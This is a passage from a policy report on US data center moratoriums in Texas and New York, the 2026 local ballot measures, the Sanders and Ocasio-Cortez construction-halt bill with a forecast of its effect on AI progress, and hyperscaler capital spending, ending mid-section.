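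One of the six is PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, including Northern Virginia, which has many data centers. In December 2025 FERC had already told PJM to write clear rules for large users at or near power plants, according to the Troutman Energy Report. FERC and Texas both want orderly rules and a fair division of costs, but FERC wants them so that data centers connect sooner, while Abbott was willing to make finished ones wait.

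### The grid as a tool of AI policy

Texas regulators held up projects worth billions of dollars within a day. They also got nearly every developer to answer questions that companies often refuse to discuss in public. ERCOT's records and its power to withhold final approval are most of what a government needs for a construction moratorium.

The records could also help with monitoring AI. Epoch AI often has to guess who will use a data center, while ERCOT can ask for the data center's contract with its customer. An AI regulator with access to these records could identify most large grid-connected sites in Texas before their chips arrived. But Senate Bill 6 restricts who may see much of this information, so sharing it would probably require a new law, which could also add a question about chips.

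Grid records are much less useful for a training cap, since they cannot show how large a run was.

ERCOT would have no legal basis today to order a power cut to enforce a training pause, even though new sites have equipment that lets utilities curtail them. A cut would also have the same drawbacks here as at Abilene. Senate Bill 6 requires the commission to support business development, keep the grid reliable and avoid leaving other customers to pay for unused infrastructure. A developer that met those conditions and lost its connection because of a training run would have a strong case in court.

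The mandate also determines when a restriction ends. Abbott's office let permits resume once ERCOT had collected information on community impacts, and ERCOT will have little reason to hold back a project that passes the checks on its power supply and finances. If lawmakers address water, noise and household bills, Hinojosa will have achieved what she promised, and data centers can then connect and train models of any size.

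## New York's moratorium and the November 2026 ballot measures

The Texas audit held up some data centers that were ready to switch on. New York intervened at a much earlier stage, by withholding environmental permits from projects still in planning. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided on local restrictions and supported nearly all of them. Supporters of these restrictions argued mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, and hardly mentioned AI training.

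### From town boards to governors

Disputes like the one in Saline Township multiplied in 2026. By August, local governments had enacted more than 530 laws that ban or restrict data centers, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) lists the usual complaints: noise, power demand, pollution, water use and secrecy about the deals. In Festus, Missouri, four city council members lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data center.

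Governors adjusted their positions too. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro had generally supported data centers but restricted them after his Republican opponent called him too favorable to tech firms, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). New York's Kathy Hochul said in May that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium." She imposed one in July and then made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

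Maine almost acted first. Its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay (CNA, 2026).

### New York's bill and the governor's order

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. On July 14, Governor Hochul issued Executive Order 62 instead of signing the bill. The order made New York the first state with a statewide data center moratorium, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill and had done neither by November 23, when WXXI News published *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

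The table is based on the text of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), and on Foley & Lardner's account of the order, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What stops | All new approvals from the state's environmental department | The department's new discretionary permits |
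| Duration | One year | Until the state completes an environmental review, about a year by Hochul's estimate |
| Main exemptions | Permit renewals, sites already under construction, public research institutions | Applications that were already complete, sites mainly for uses such as manufacturing, medical care or education |
| Electricity costs | Large data centers pay their own, through a separate class of rates | No new rates |

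A discretionary permit is one that officials can refuse or attach conditions to after weighing a project's effects.

Most of the demand comes from projects much larger than 20 or 50 megawatts, so the choice between those thresholds has a limited effect. The bill's sponsor counted 28 large data centers waiting for a grid connection in New York, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts, or about 350 megawatts each on average, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would also have stopped smaller regional facilities. By the conversion used for Texas, a 20-megawatt site with recent chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks, so even the lower threshold would not exclude training at recent frontier scale.

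The exemptions could matter more for individual projects. A developer with a complete application but no construction under way could continue under the order, while the bill would have stopped it. A developer who had started building but still needed a discretionary permit would be stopped by the order but could have continued under the bill.

The two measures also end differently. The bill gives the state up to 18 months to finish its environmental report but halts permits for only 12, so permits could resume before officials had the findings. The order avoids this because it lasts until the review is complete, but it has no fixed deadline, so a slow review would prolong the moratorium.

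Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the bill. Its president called Hochul's position "pretty moderate." Under the order, large projects could still go ahead later, on terms the state is working out. Network World reports that one proposal is for developers to pay host communities $1 million per megawatt of expected demand. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of capital cost, this would add only 3 or 4 percent to the price of an AI data center. A hyperscaler could easily afford that, especially if the payment shortened a dispute with neighbors.

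### What voters decided on November 3

Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review (2026). The count includes some results that were not yet certified. The measures included bans, size limits, temporary moratoriums, rules on tax incentives and requirements for voter approval. Some were advisory questions with no legal force.

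Other counts are slightly higher. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 45 measures the morning after the election, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later reported 44 approved restrictions. Both used a tracker run by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. The counts probably differ because each source has its own definition of a separate data center measure.

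Ohio's total of 21 measures depends on the counting rules. The list in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) adds up to 21 only if four rezoning votes in Wilmington count separately and votes to recall local officials are excluded.

| Ohio measures | Number | Vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on data centers above 25 MW | 7 | 61–80% |
| Ban above 7.5 MW (Urbana) | 1 | 77% |
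| Ban on all data centers | 3 | 76–82% |
| Reversal of rezoning (Wilmington) | 4 | At least 79% |
| Citywide vote on large developments (Grove City) | 1 | 54.6% |
| Zoning review for high-impact development | 2 | 53–60% |
| Financial guarantees and noise rules (Perry) | 1 | 87% |
| Rejection of a developer agreement or of an advisory question in favor of data centers | 2 | 82–87% |

Outright bans did better than extra reviews, which suggests that many voters wanted more than a say in the process. The comparison is loose, though, because each community voted on a different question. Voters also recalled Urbana's mayor and three Piqua city commissioners.

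*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that all seven measures in Illinois went against data centers. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. One of the strictest measures passed in Kansas, where voters banned for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water per day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). That article's headline is wrong about the country as a whole, since many of the measures were not bans.

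The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. The proposal would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital is already building there, and the mayor objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

People seem to use the common limit of 25 megawatts to distinguish, roughly, between ordinary and hyperscale data centers. Critics quoted by the National Law Review say that demand is hard to measure, that utilities often set their own thresholds for large customers higher, and that the limit reflects outdated figures for data center size.

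A statewide limit would be much harder to avoid than these local ones. Campaigners in Ohio want to amend the state constitution to ban new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. They needed 413,488 valid signatures by July 1 to get the proposal on the 2026 ballot, according to MultiState (2026). They did not qualify, but they are still collecting signatures. Ohio has more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction. If the amendment passed in a later year, it could also threaten the unfinished buildings of OpenAI's Pike County campus, unless existing approvals protected them.

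### What the polls measured

People are most negative when pollsters ask about a data center near their home. Gallup found that about 71 percent of US adults opposed building data centers in their area and barely a quarter were in favor, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026). In an August Heatmap survey, 75 percent opposed data center development in their communities. Six in ten people told the Pew Research Center they would not be comfortable with a new data center in their area.

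Such answers don't necessarily imply support for a general ban, because someone can oppose a nearby data center and still want the country to build them. Questions about policy are more informative. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. That month, an Ohio Northern University poll found 57 percent support for legal restrictions and megawatt caps on hyperscale development. New Yorkers supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one in a Siena University poll.

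It is unclear how many people based their votes on AI data centers. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 2 percent of likely New York voters named them as the most important issue in their choice for governor. But in an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Both results could be accurate. Quinnipiac allowed only one answer, and 41 percent chose the economy or the cost of living, which may include worries about electricity bills. Voters in the NBC poll could name a factor without ranking it against others.

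The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so a voter who feared a higher electricity bill and one who feared losing control of AI could have given the same answer. The poll therefore cannot confirm the view of an investment analyst, quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. None of these polls asked about limits on training, so they provide little evidence of how popular a training cap would be.

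### How a data center can raise a household's bill

A new data center can raise other customers' bills in several ways, first by requiring grid upgrades. A utility that builds transmission lines and substations for a data center normally recovers the cost over many years, along with a return for its investors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the upgrades cost $500 million and the utility recovers 10 percent of that each year. Each of a million households would pay $50 per year, or about $4 per month, if they shared the whole charge, and nothing if the data center paid it.

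Electricity itself can also become more expensive. When demand grows faster than supply, grid operators have to use costlier power plants, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. Charging the data center for its own substation does not prevent this.

Finally, a utility may build for demand that never arrives. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in 2025 that the remaining customers would then have to pay for the new capacity. This risk is serious where many requests to connect to the grid are speculative, as in Texas.

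New York's bill addresses all three problems. Large data centers would pay their own class of electricity rates, which would have to cover the cost of the upgrades and the utility's return on them. A yearly adjustment would charge data centers for any increase in energy prices they caused. The state could also require financial guarantees in case a project failed. The yearly adjustment would be the hardest part, since regulators would have to estimate what prices would have been without the data centers.

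A data center reduces what other customers have to pay if it contributes more toward the existing grid than it adds in costs. Whether it does depends on how regulators set the rates and on whether there is spare capacity.

The evidence that data centers have already raised bills is strongest for wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. By the market monitor's estimate, data centers caused at most 19 percentage points of the 76 percent increase there, and other factors caused most of it. If wholesale power had made up half of a household's bill, the data centers' share would have raised the bill by up to about 10 percent once it was passed on in full.

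Some of the other evidence used in the debate is weaker than it is made to seem. The Atlantic Council cites a study's estimate that an average household's bill could rise by $14 to $37 per month by 2040, but this is a projection. In Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, an advocate for the bill says that a quarter of New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills, even without the rapid buildout of AI data centers. This helps explain why people fear further increases, but it does not show that data centers caused the earlier ones.

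In March 2026, large technology companies signed a voluntary federal ratepayer pledge, promising to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. New York's bill would let state regulators enforce a similar principle through electricity rates.

### How much construction the opposition stops

In the two years to mid-2025, local opposition blocked or delayed data center projects worth $64 billion, according to the Atlantic Council. That would be about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. If the $64 billion covers only buildings and power equipment, not chips, it could represent 6 or 7 gigawatts.

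Even then, the total would not measure how much computing capacity the opposition prevented. It combines blocked projects with delayed ones, so a data center that opens six months late can count as much as one that is never built. A developer may also build a rejected project in the next county, and some rejected projects might have failed anyway for lack of customers or financing. To measure the effect on compute, a tracker would have to follow each developer after the rejection and subtract whatever the developer built elsewhere.

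New York's moratorium raises a similar problem. Hochul's order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in the state's grid queue in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). If only 13 percent of that demand were firm, the same share that Texas's grid operator provisionally classed as base load, the order would affect about 1.6 gigawatts. That is 8 percent of the facility power that Epoch AI was tracking worldwide in late November.

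New York's moratorium might not delay the data centers it covers by a full year. Matt Kimball, an analyst quoted by Network World, says a data center takes three to five years from when its site is chosen to when it first uses power. Developers can spend part of the pause on design, financing and grid studies. Kimball expects the rules New York writes during the pause to matter more than the pause itself.

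**Projects already approved.** Many projects are far enough along to escape new restrictions. State laws often protect vested rights, which let a developer finish a project under the rules that applied when it was approved, especially if the developer has spent money relying on those rules. WVXU expects permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned. La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers* reports that projects in several Minnesota cities mostly moved forward despite loud opposition, unless courts slowed them.

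Developers have also gone to court, according to Mondaq (2026). One sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million, arguing that the county had no power to impose its moratorium. The county rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. In Chatham County, North Carolina, another developer says it spent over $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed that zoning allowed it. In Imperial County, California, the developer of a very large project argues that public opposition alone does not create the immediate threat required for an emergency moratorium.

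These cases suggest that a carefully prepared restriction is more likely to survive than a hasty one. They also give small governments a reason to avoid restrictions, because even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend.

When New York announced its pause in July, Kimball expected cloud companies to direct new AI capacity to states such as Georgia, Ohio, Texas and Utah. But Texas paused grid connections in August, cities across Ohio adopted limits in November, and Georgia and Texas elected governors who had campaigned partly on a moratorium. Texas matters most because it has about a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in the Free Press Journal.

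Relocating data centers should become harder if more states adopt moratoriums like New York's. City restrictions are a much smaller obstacle, since a developer can often find land just outside the city. According to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026), measures like the one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage is building a Stargate site, have far less force than state bans.

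A developer can also divide a large project into parts that each stay below the threshold. In 2022 the Netherlands restricted hyperscale data centers to two locations, but in January 2026 Microsoft won approval for a project split into three towers, each small enough to avoid the restriction. New York's bill would make this harder because it counts commonly owned facilities on the same site as one data center. It would not stop a company from linking smaller sites in different places.

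Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) reported that at least 11 states had proposed restrictions by April 2026, when investment was still accelerating. The November votes came too late to affect that investment, though they may deter some future projects. So far, local opposition has probably changed where and when companies build more than how much compute they get.

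A construction moratorium may even help some data center owners. According to the National Law Review, early market commentary suggests that operating data centers and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable, because new restrictions protect them from competition and could let their owners charge higher rents. A company that already had enough capacity could therefore tolerate a moratorium, or profit from it, even if it would fight a training cap.

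### The case for and against a moratorium

The main argument for a moratorium is that a data center is hard to undo. If a state approves a project before it writes rules on water, noise and electricity rates, the project may operate under the old terms for decades. New York had 30 applications pending, so rules that took a year to write could have come too late for many of them. A pause also gives communities more bargaining power, since developers who want to build have a reason to accept conditions.

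Opponents say a state can write rules without stopping construction. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, asked why she had not brought everyone together to solve the problem instead of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world." A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce puts past and planned data center investment in Ohio at $40 billion through 2030. Communities that restrict data centers could lose jobs and tax revenue to those that don't, although the industry has an interest in making those benefits sound large.

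The Georgetown Climate Center calls moratoriums "a blunt policy instrument" and suggests that more transparency, consultation and conservation could resolve some complaints beforehand. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, by Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, objects to relying on moratoriums because companies still have to be held accountable. A halt to new construction does nothing by itself about the pollution, water use or electricity costs of data centers that are already running.

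That objection is persuasive when a moratorium is the whole policy, but less so in New York, where the pause is supposed to produce new rules. Still, lawmakers may not agree on rules once public attention fades. In Illinois, negotiations over a statewide bill on data centers' water and energy use broke down in the first legislative session after the election, even though every local measure in the state had gone against the industry. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that the House sponsor said "everything" remained unresolved.

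Temporary halts on data centers abroad have ended in different ways. Amsterdam imposed a one-year moratorium in 2019 and later barred new data centers until at least 2030. Around Dublin, the grid operator effectively blocked new connections from 2021, but the freeze ended in December 2025 with a requirement that new data centers generate their own power on site. Developers could then build again because the restriction had been about strain on the grid, and they had a way to relieve it.

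American moratoriums could end in the same way if developers paid for their power, used less water and compensated their neighbors. People who want to limit AI training would then lose most of these allies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are trying to connect the two causes with a federal bill that would halt construction until lawmakers protect the public from the dangers of AI.

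## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill: a national halt to construction

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a matching bill in the House on June 24. The legislation would halt the construction of AI data centers across the United States until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Unlike most state and local restrictions, it explicitly addresses the dangers of AI, but it would not restrict training.

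### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counts a site as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first covers a site of any size whose operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The second covers a site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that cools its hardware with liquid. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack are enough to reach the 20-kilowatt threshold.

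Adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites with the same owner or operator count as one data center, so a company could not avoid the rule by splitting a campus into smaller sites. It is unclear whether a fiber link like the one between Microsoft's Fairwater sites would make two sites "connected".

If the bill became law, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed" from that day. Crews would have to stop work on half-finished sites, probably including six of the seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI counted in April. New York's legislature, by contrast, chose to exempt half-finished sites.

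The bill does not define upgrading either. Its definition of a data center includes server racks, so it may well forbid replacing old racks with new ones. In that case, American AI compute would slowly shrink as chips failed. If officials allowed replacements, compute could still grow, because by Epoch AI's figures, replacing H100s with GB200s would give a site about 68 percent more computing capacity for the same IT power.

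### What would end the halt

Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities they affect.

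One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Some of the conditions are hard to meet literally, since no law can guarantee that a data center never raises anyone's utility bill. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. More importantly, construction would remain halted until Congress acted, so a Senate minority large enough to block a bill could prolong the moratorium.

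The first condition comes closest to AI safety regulation, but it applies to the release of a product, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without review. Construction could resume once the new laws were in place, and nothing in the bill would limit the size of training runs.

The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its energy and water use, noise, wages and "all financial vehicles" involved in its operation. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the information. The reports would not have to state how many chips a data center has or what they compute. But the bill sets only minimum contents for the reports, so a secretary who wanted to monitor AI training could try to add questions about it.

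### The ban on chip exports

The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. The United States would not yet have such laws itself, so probably no country would qualify to receive these exports at first. The ban would apply to allies as well as China. It has no end date, so it would continue after American construction resumed.

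American companies design the chips that provide well over 90 percent of the world's AI compute. If the government enforced the bill, they could sell few AI chips abroad and would have few new places to install them at home. That would slow the growth of AI compute in most of the world. Enforcement would be difficult because most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan and smugglers have already evaded narrower export rules.

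### How far the bill is about AI safety

The bill's official title calls for legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Its findings, which explain the reasons for the bill and impose no duties, begin with ten examples of warnings and plans from scientists and business leaders. Six of them concern jobs. Only one, from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, gives a figure for the risk of human extinction, which he puts at 10 to 20 percent.

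A second list in the findings covers calls for regulation and pauses, including the 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. The findings therefore cite calls for a training pause to support a construction moratorium. They also quote the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who would support slowing down if other countries did too, although the bill's halt would not depend on other countries.

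The sponsors have presented the bill somewhat differently. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), mentions surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills before the "existential harm AI poses to our society". Her summary of the conditions also replaces the bill's reference to the future of humanity with one to long-term economic and social stability.

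### Support and prospects

Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone. The House version started with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, and went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When the sponsors announced the bill, the Associated Press wrote in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

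Support grew after Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Jim McGovern, a cosponsor, joined a news conference for the bill on November 17 (NewsRadio 560 WHYN, *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also favors a moratorium, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for one the week after the election.

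Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to start with a pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Her proposal is closer to a training pause than Sanders's bill is.

The public seems to favor less construction nationally as well as locally. An ABC News poll cited in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centers in the United States and 72 percent opposed building them in their own communities.

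Getting enough votes in Congress would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A far milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, passed the House 417 to 3 but stalled in the Senate on a 57-to-43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

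Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so even if all of them supported a moratorium, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. President Trump supports building more data centers and would presumably veto the bill. Overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators if all 100 senators voted, as well as two-thirds of the House.

Not all Democrats would vote for the bill. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants strict federal standards while "welcoming those investments", according to Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners* (2026). Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguishes lawmakers who demand accountability from those willing to halt construction nationally.

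Narrower bills have a better chance of passing. One would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. Others would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, and still others would keep them off public land. A national halt before the next president takes office in January 2029 seems very unlikely.

### Stopping growth or limiting what exists

A construction halt would stop most of the growth in AI compute but leave developers free to use the chips they already have. A developer can train a larger model on the same chips by running them for longer. The 100,000 H100s that reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days could perform about 30 times that much computation in a year.

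The largest sites have even more room for growth. In a hundred days, Colossus 2 could complete a run over a hundred times the size of a recent frontier run. If frontier runs continued to grow fivefold per year, they would take about three years to reach that size. A halt to construction alone would not prevent that growth.

In practice developers would run short of chips earlier, because they also need them to run experiments and serve customers. OpenAI's final training runs seem to use less than an eighth of its compute. It could make them about eight times larger without new chips, but it would have to stop nearly all its other computing and lose its revenue from users. As demand grew, the price of computing time would rise, and training would have to compete with more profitable uses. A halt could therefore make large runs more expensive, but it would not forbid them as a training cap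 or pause would.

Algorithms would also keep improving, but perhaps more slowly because researchers need compute to test new ideas. The value of a halt depends heavily on the size of that slowdown.

### A model of how much time a halt would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that estimates when AI will reach certain levels of ability. In an online discussion of the bill, one of the model's developers ran it with the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, to estimate the effect of stopping the growth of compute. An "automated coder" is an AI system that can do all of a leading developer's coding work.

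| | No halt | Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Growth stops at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder arrives | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Further time until superintelligence | 1.3 years | Well over 5 years | 4 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, while stopping it two years later delays it by only about one. The developer also made a simplified calculation to explain the result. It assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research 2.5 times as productive, and that a hundredfold increase in labor makes it about three times as productive:

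yearly growth in research effort = 2.5^log₁₀(growth in compute) × √3^log₁₀(growth in labor)

Compute for experiments is growing about threefold per year, and this growth is projected in the model to slow to twofold by 2030. It multiplies research effort by about 1.3 to 1.55 per year. Labor grows 1.5- to 2-fold per year and multiplies research effort by only 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort, on a logarithmic scale.

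Without that growth, algorithmic progress eventually falls to about 30 percent of its normal speed. The fall is gradual because developers have as many chips on the first day of a halt as they would have had without one. Over the first 12 years, algorithmic progress averages about half its normal speed. Training runs also stop benefiting from a growing supply of chips, which roughly halves overall progress again, to about a quarter of its normal speed.

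The timing matters so much because a halt affects only new chips. At the model's growth rates, developers would have four to nine times as many chips in 2029 as in 2027. They would also be only 1.2 years from an automated coder instead of 3.2, so the shortage would have less time to build up. A later halt would still slow the last stage before superintelligence, which in this run would arrive in 2035 instead of 2031.

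The 2029 column is more relevant to the bill, since Trump could veto a halt until then. The run also assumes that compute for training and experiments completely stops growing. But under the bill, developers could still move chips from serving users to research, and some construction would continue abroad.

A single run is weak evidence for any particular date. It used one person's parameters, some of which came from interviews and surveys, in a modified and unreleased version of the model. The simplified calculation starts from the same assumptions, so it isn't an independent check. If research depended less on experiments, the delay could be much shorter. The conclusion that an earlier halt leads to a longer delay is more reliable, because it follows from the growth of the stock.

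### The debate among people worried about AI risk

People who want to slow AI development disagree about whether the bill would help. Supporters hope it would build political will. If Congress banned something with the stated aim of preventing dangerous AI, it could close gaps in the ban later, and researchers and other governments would see that it took the danger seriously. A more doubtful supporter points out that a country willing to ban data centers might already be willing to do more, in which case the ban would reflect political will rather than create it.

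The bill has one advantage here over state moratoriums because its conditions for ending the halt include federal review of AI products. But many voters who dislike data centers may not care about that condition, and Congress could drop it to reach a deal.

Another worry is that the United States would slow down alone just after its investment had spurred China to compete harder. Others reply that the American lead would last for some time, and a rough calculation supports them. If recent growth continued through 2026, the United States would start 2027 with about 38 million H100-equivalents and China with about 5 million. If China then relied on domestic chips, and annual production doubled every year from about 0.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it would catch up with the halted US total in 2031. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to grow more slowly than that, but large-scale smuggling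 could shorten the lead.

The third dispute is about whether construction is the right target. Some critics think existing chips are enough for superhuman AI once algorithms improve, so a halt would only delay it. One guessed that even if all chip production worldwide stopped, superhuman AI would take 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive.

The reply is that many algorithmic advances depend on scale. MIT FutureTech, a research group, found that switching from an older design to the modern transformer cut compute needs by a factor of 6.3 in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore overlook the ideas that matter most at large scale.

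A less common argument for a halt is that language models may never lead to human-level AI. If so, data center construction is drawing talent and funding away from more promising approaches, and a halt might redirect them. But other approaches would probably need the same chips, and a national ban could discourage investment in AI research in general. The argument seems too speculative to settle whether construction should be halted.

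Much of the disagreement stems from how soon people expect dangerous AI. If it is a year or two away, existing chips may be enough to build it and a construction halt would do little, but a halt could delay it by years if it is a decade away. Several people in the discussion would prefer a worldwide ban on frontier training, enforced by the United States and China, and see the bill as a partial step at best.

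### An objection from the left

Some people on the left also oppose the bill. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that blocking data centers is a tempting shortcut that doesn't give the public control over how AI develops. It also warns that a moratorium would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop. Scarcity could make existing data centers more valuable, and the export ban could keep chips from poorer countries that have not passed comparable laws.

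The bill's defenders can reply that it puts new construction under democratic oversight by requiring federal review and community consent before building resumes. But that oversight depends on Congress agreeing on the new laws. Until then, existing data centers would be subject to reports and inspections, and their owners could keep training models without anyone's approval.

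## Alphabet and the other hyperscalers: what a cap or pause would now cost

Any limit on AI training or construction would now interrupt a large amount of spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects, about $2.3 billion per day. How much they would lose depends on the kind of limit and on how much of the money is already spent, owed under contract or only planned.

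### Spending since 2024

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as land, buildings and servers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles capex figures for the five hyperscalers from company filings and forecasts. Figures are in billions of dollars, except in the last row.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
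|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Total as a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The totals include spending on more than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses, and Microsoft's and Oracle's past figures follow fiscal years that end in mid-year. The last row compares worldwide spending with US output, which is partly why it is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Even so, the growth is still large. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

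The four largest companies made over $515 billion in capital expenditures in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and their third-quarter spending was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Their combined forecast for the full year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 and $745 billion in July. In October the top of that range fell to $740 billion, after Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 to $170 billion and Meta raised the lower end of its own.

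Microsoft's cut does not suggest that it wants fewer data centers. The company said other companies had delivered some capacity late, and its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

No company has published a formal capex forecast for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars, which is close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion for the same four. Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and decline in 2029, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

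Capex also leaves out some of the buildout. Meta owns only 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost a total of $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings. Other investors therefore have about $33 billion at stake that may never appear in Meta's capex.

### Alphabet's cash

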